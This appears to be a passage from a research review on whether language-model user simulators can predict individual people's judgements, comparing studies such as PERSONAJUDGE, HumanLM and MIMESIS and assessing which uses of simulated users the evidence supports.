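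Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.23. The two studies may disagree mainly because their new questions differed in how closely they related to the known answers. Someone's views on religion and family can help predict a lot about their other answers to a social survey, but much less about whether they would share a particular news article. For Ruth, this suggests that a simulator needs information about how she has handled similar conflicts, and that her life story may not be enough.

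#### The person's own judgements as examples

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses, choosing one response or "neutral". The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. A language model received up to eight of one annotator's judgements and had to predict that annotator's answers to 60 other comparisons.

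The recommended version used eight judgements with the annotator's explanations. It predicted 58.1% of answers correctly on which response was less harmful, compared with 48.2% for the same model without examples. On which response was more helpful, the figures were 55.8% and 50.0%. Explanations helped more than records of where the annotator had clicked, and those records often made predictions worse. On average, predictions barely improved when the number of examples rose from four to eight.

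He and colleagues also ran a control that PReF and FSPO's user studies lacked, in which they gave the model another annotator's examples. Averaged over all versions, using the right person's examples instead improved accuracy by about 3 points for harmfulness and 4 for helpfulness. So the model learned a little about individuals, but its predictions were not reliably better than always giving an annotator's own most common answer.

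The cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority are the most relevant to personal weights. In these cases, the simulators gave the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time. He et al. point out that predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong here, but random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might make better use of the examples.

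#### Simulators trained for the job

Developers train most chatbots to be helpful assistants, which may make them worse at playing ordinary people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes how Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with assistants made from them. The base models got better at predicting human behaviour with each generation of Qwen, a family of open models, but the assistants fell further behind them. So a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, general ability also did not reliably predict how closely models outside the GPT series resembled people.

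One alternative is to train a model specifically to simulate users. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, argue that models trained to copy people's messages learn their tone and favourite emoji but often get their opinions wrong. HumanLM's training works as follows:

1. The model receives a profile of a real person and something that person responded to, such as a news report.
2. It describes one aspect of the person's likely state of mind. There are six aspects: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and way of communicating.
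3. Another language model reads the person's real response and scores how well the description fits it.
4. HumanLM also writes a full response, reasoning first about the person's state of mind, and receives a score for how well its main points match the real one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise both scores.

Across six collections of real responses, such as book reviews and comments on political blogs, HumanLM averaged 13.2 on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. The untrained model scored 9.5. Training improved the match, but the trained model still missed most of what people said.

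Wu and colleagues then asked 111 people to describe themselves and respond to a post about someone's personal problem. Each person compared their response with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response seemed the most similar to 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two simulators. This shows that the training helped with people who weren't in the training data, but not how much of the similarity was specific to each participant, because many people give the same advice about the same problem, and participants saw no responses written for someone else's profile.

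HumanLM's skill did not carry over to customer service. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a version trained on opinions scored 46.9 out of 100, the lowest of four specially trained simulators and well below ordinary chatbots. Zhou and colleagues think these simulators had trouble following complex instructions. When they rewrote a GPT-5 mini prompt to correct the differences from human behaviour they had found, some behaviour became more human, but the overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

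*MIMESIS* (2026) compares a newer nine-billion-parameter simulator with much larger general models. On conversations between real users and chatbots from Wu and colleagues' collection, it scored 53.0, compared with 33.1 for GPT-5.5, 29.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 29.8 for HumanLM. But Wu and colleagues could not build profiles for these users, because they had no reliable way to tell who wrote what. A high score on this test therefore means that a simulator continues conversations as users do, which is useful for testing chatbots but is weak evidence that it can match a known person's priorities. GPT-5.5 did better on a test of difficult social situations, scoring 70.9 to the new simulator's 66.4.

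Two other studies looked at individuals. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tested whether models could predict how particular learners would rate feedback on their work. Without examples of a learner's ratings, correlations were around 0.1 for many models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.48 in one setting. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires and found that many models stayed close to the average answer, which could give them a low average error without reflecting the person. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits.

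The reply is therefore partly right. Two-hour interviews and special training can produce much better simulators than the one in PRISM-X, at least for survey opinions. But for judgements that trade off one thing a person cares about against another, better data and newer models have so far helped little or not at all, and few studies have tested this directly.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

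The safest use of simulated users is **finding faults before a study with people**. They can reveal that an assistant asks the same question twice, ignores a correction or crashes after ten messages. These faults matter whether or not the simulated user resembles a real person. Finding no faults is less informative than finding one, because simulated users tend to be patient and volunteer information.

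**Comparing systems that differ a lot** is also reasonable, if people check the result. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The researcher can then report whether the ranking stays the same. Kirk and colleagues' results support such comparisons when the differences are large, as between fine-tuning and prompting. They also recommend presenting options in random order and starting some conversations from current news, which would reduce two of the problems they found.

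Measuring what personalisation adds requires real people. In PRISM-X, the personal and pooled models differed by 1.5 points out of 100, and the two versions of the simulation ranked them differently. A simulator can also make personalisation look too valuable. If each simulated person consistently acts out a short description, a system only has to recover that description, which is easier than learning the priorities of people who are less consistent.

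Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that current language-model judges can't reliably decide whether a person would be satisfied with an output. A developer could use a language model to check facts about the output, such as whether it followed an instruction, but would need to ask Ruth whether she would be happy to send it.

**Answering in place of a person** has the least support. If an assistant asked a simulated Ruth 50 questions and added the answers to her real ones, it would become more confident without learning anything new about her. All 50 answers would come from the same description, so any mistake in it would affect all of them, but the Bradley–Terry model would treat them as independent evidence.

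A more modest version might work, in which the assistant uses a simulator's prediction as its starting guess for Ruth's weights and penalises departures from it weakly enough that a few real judgements can overrule it. This is worth doing only if the guess predicts new users' judgements better than the group average does, which a developer could test with a few hundred volunteers. Park and colleagues' results suggest basing the guess on an interview, because a paragraph of self-description would probably add little. Their results on economic games give reason to expect the guess to be less accurate when values conflict, so the assistant should still ask Ruth about the reference for her former colleague.
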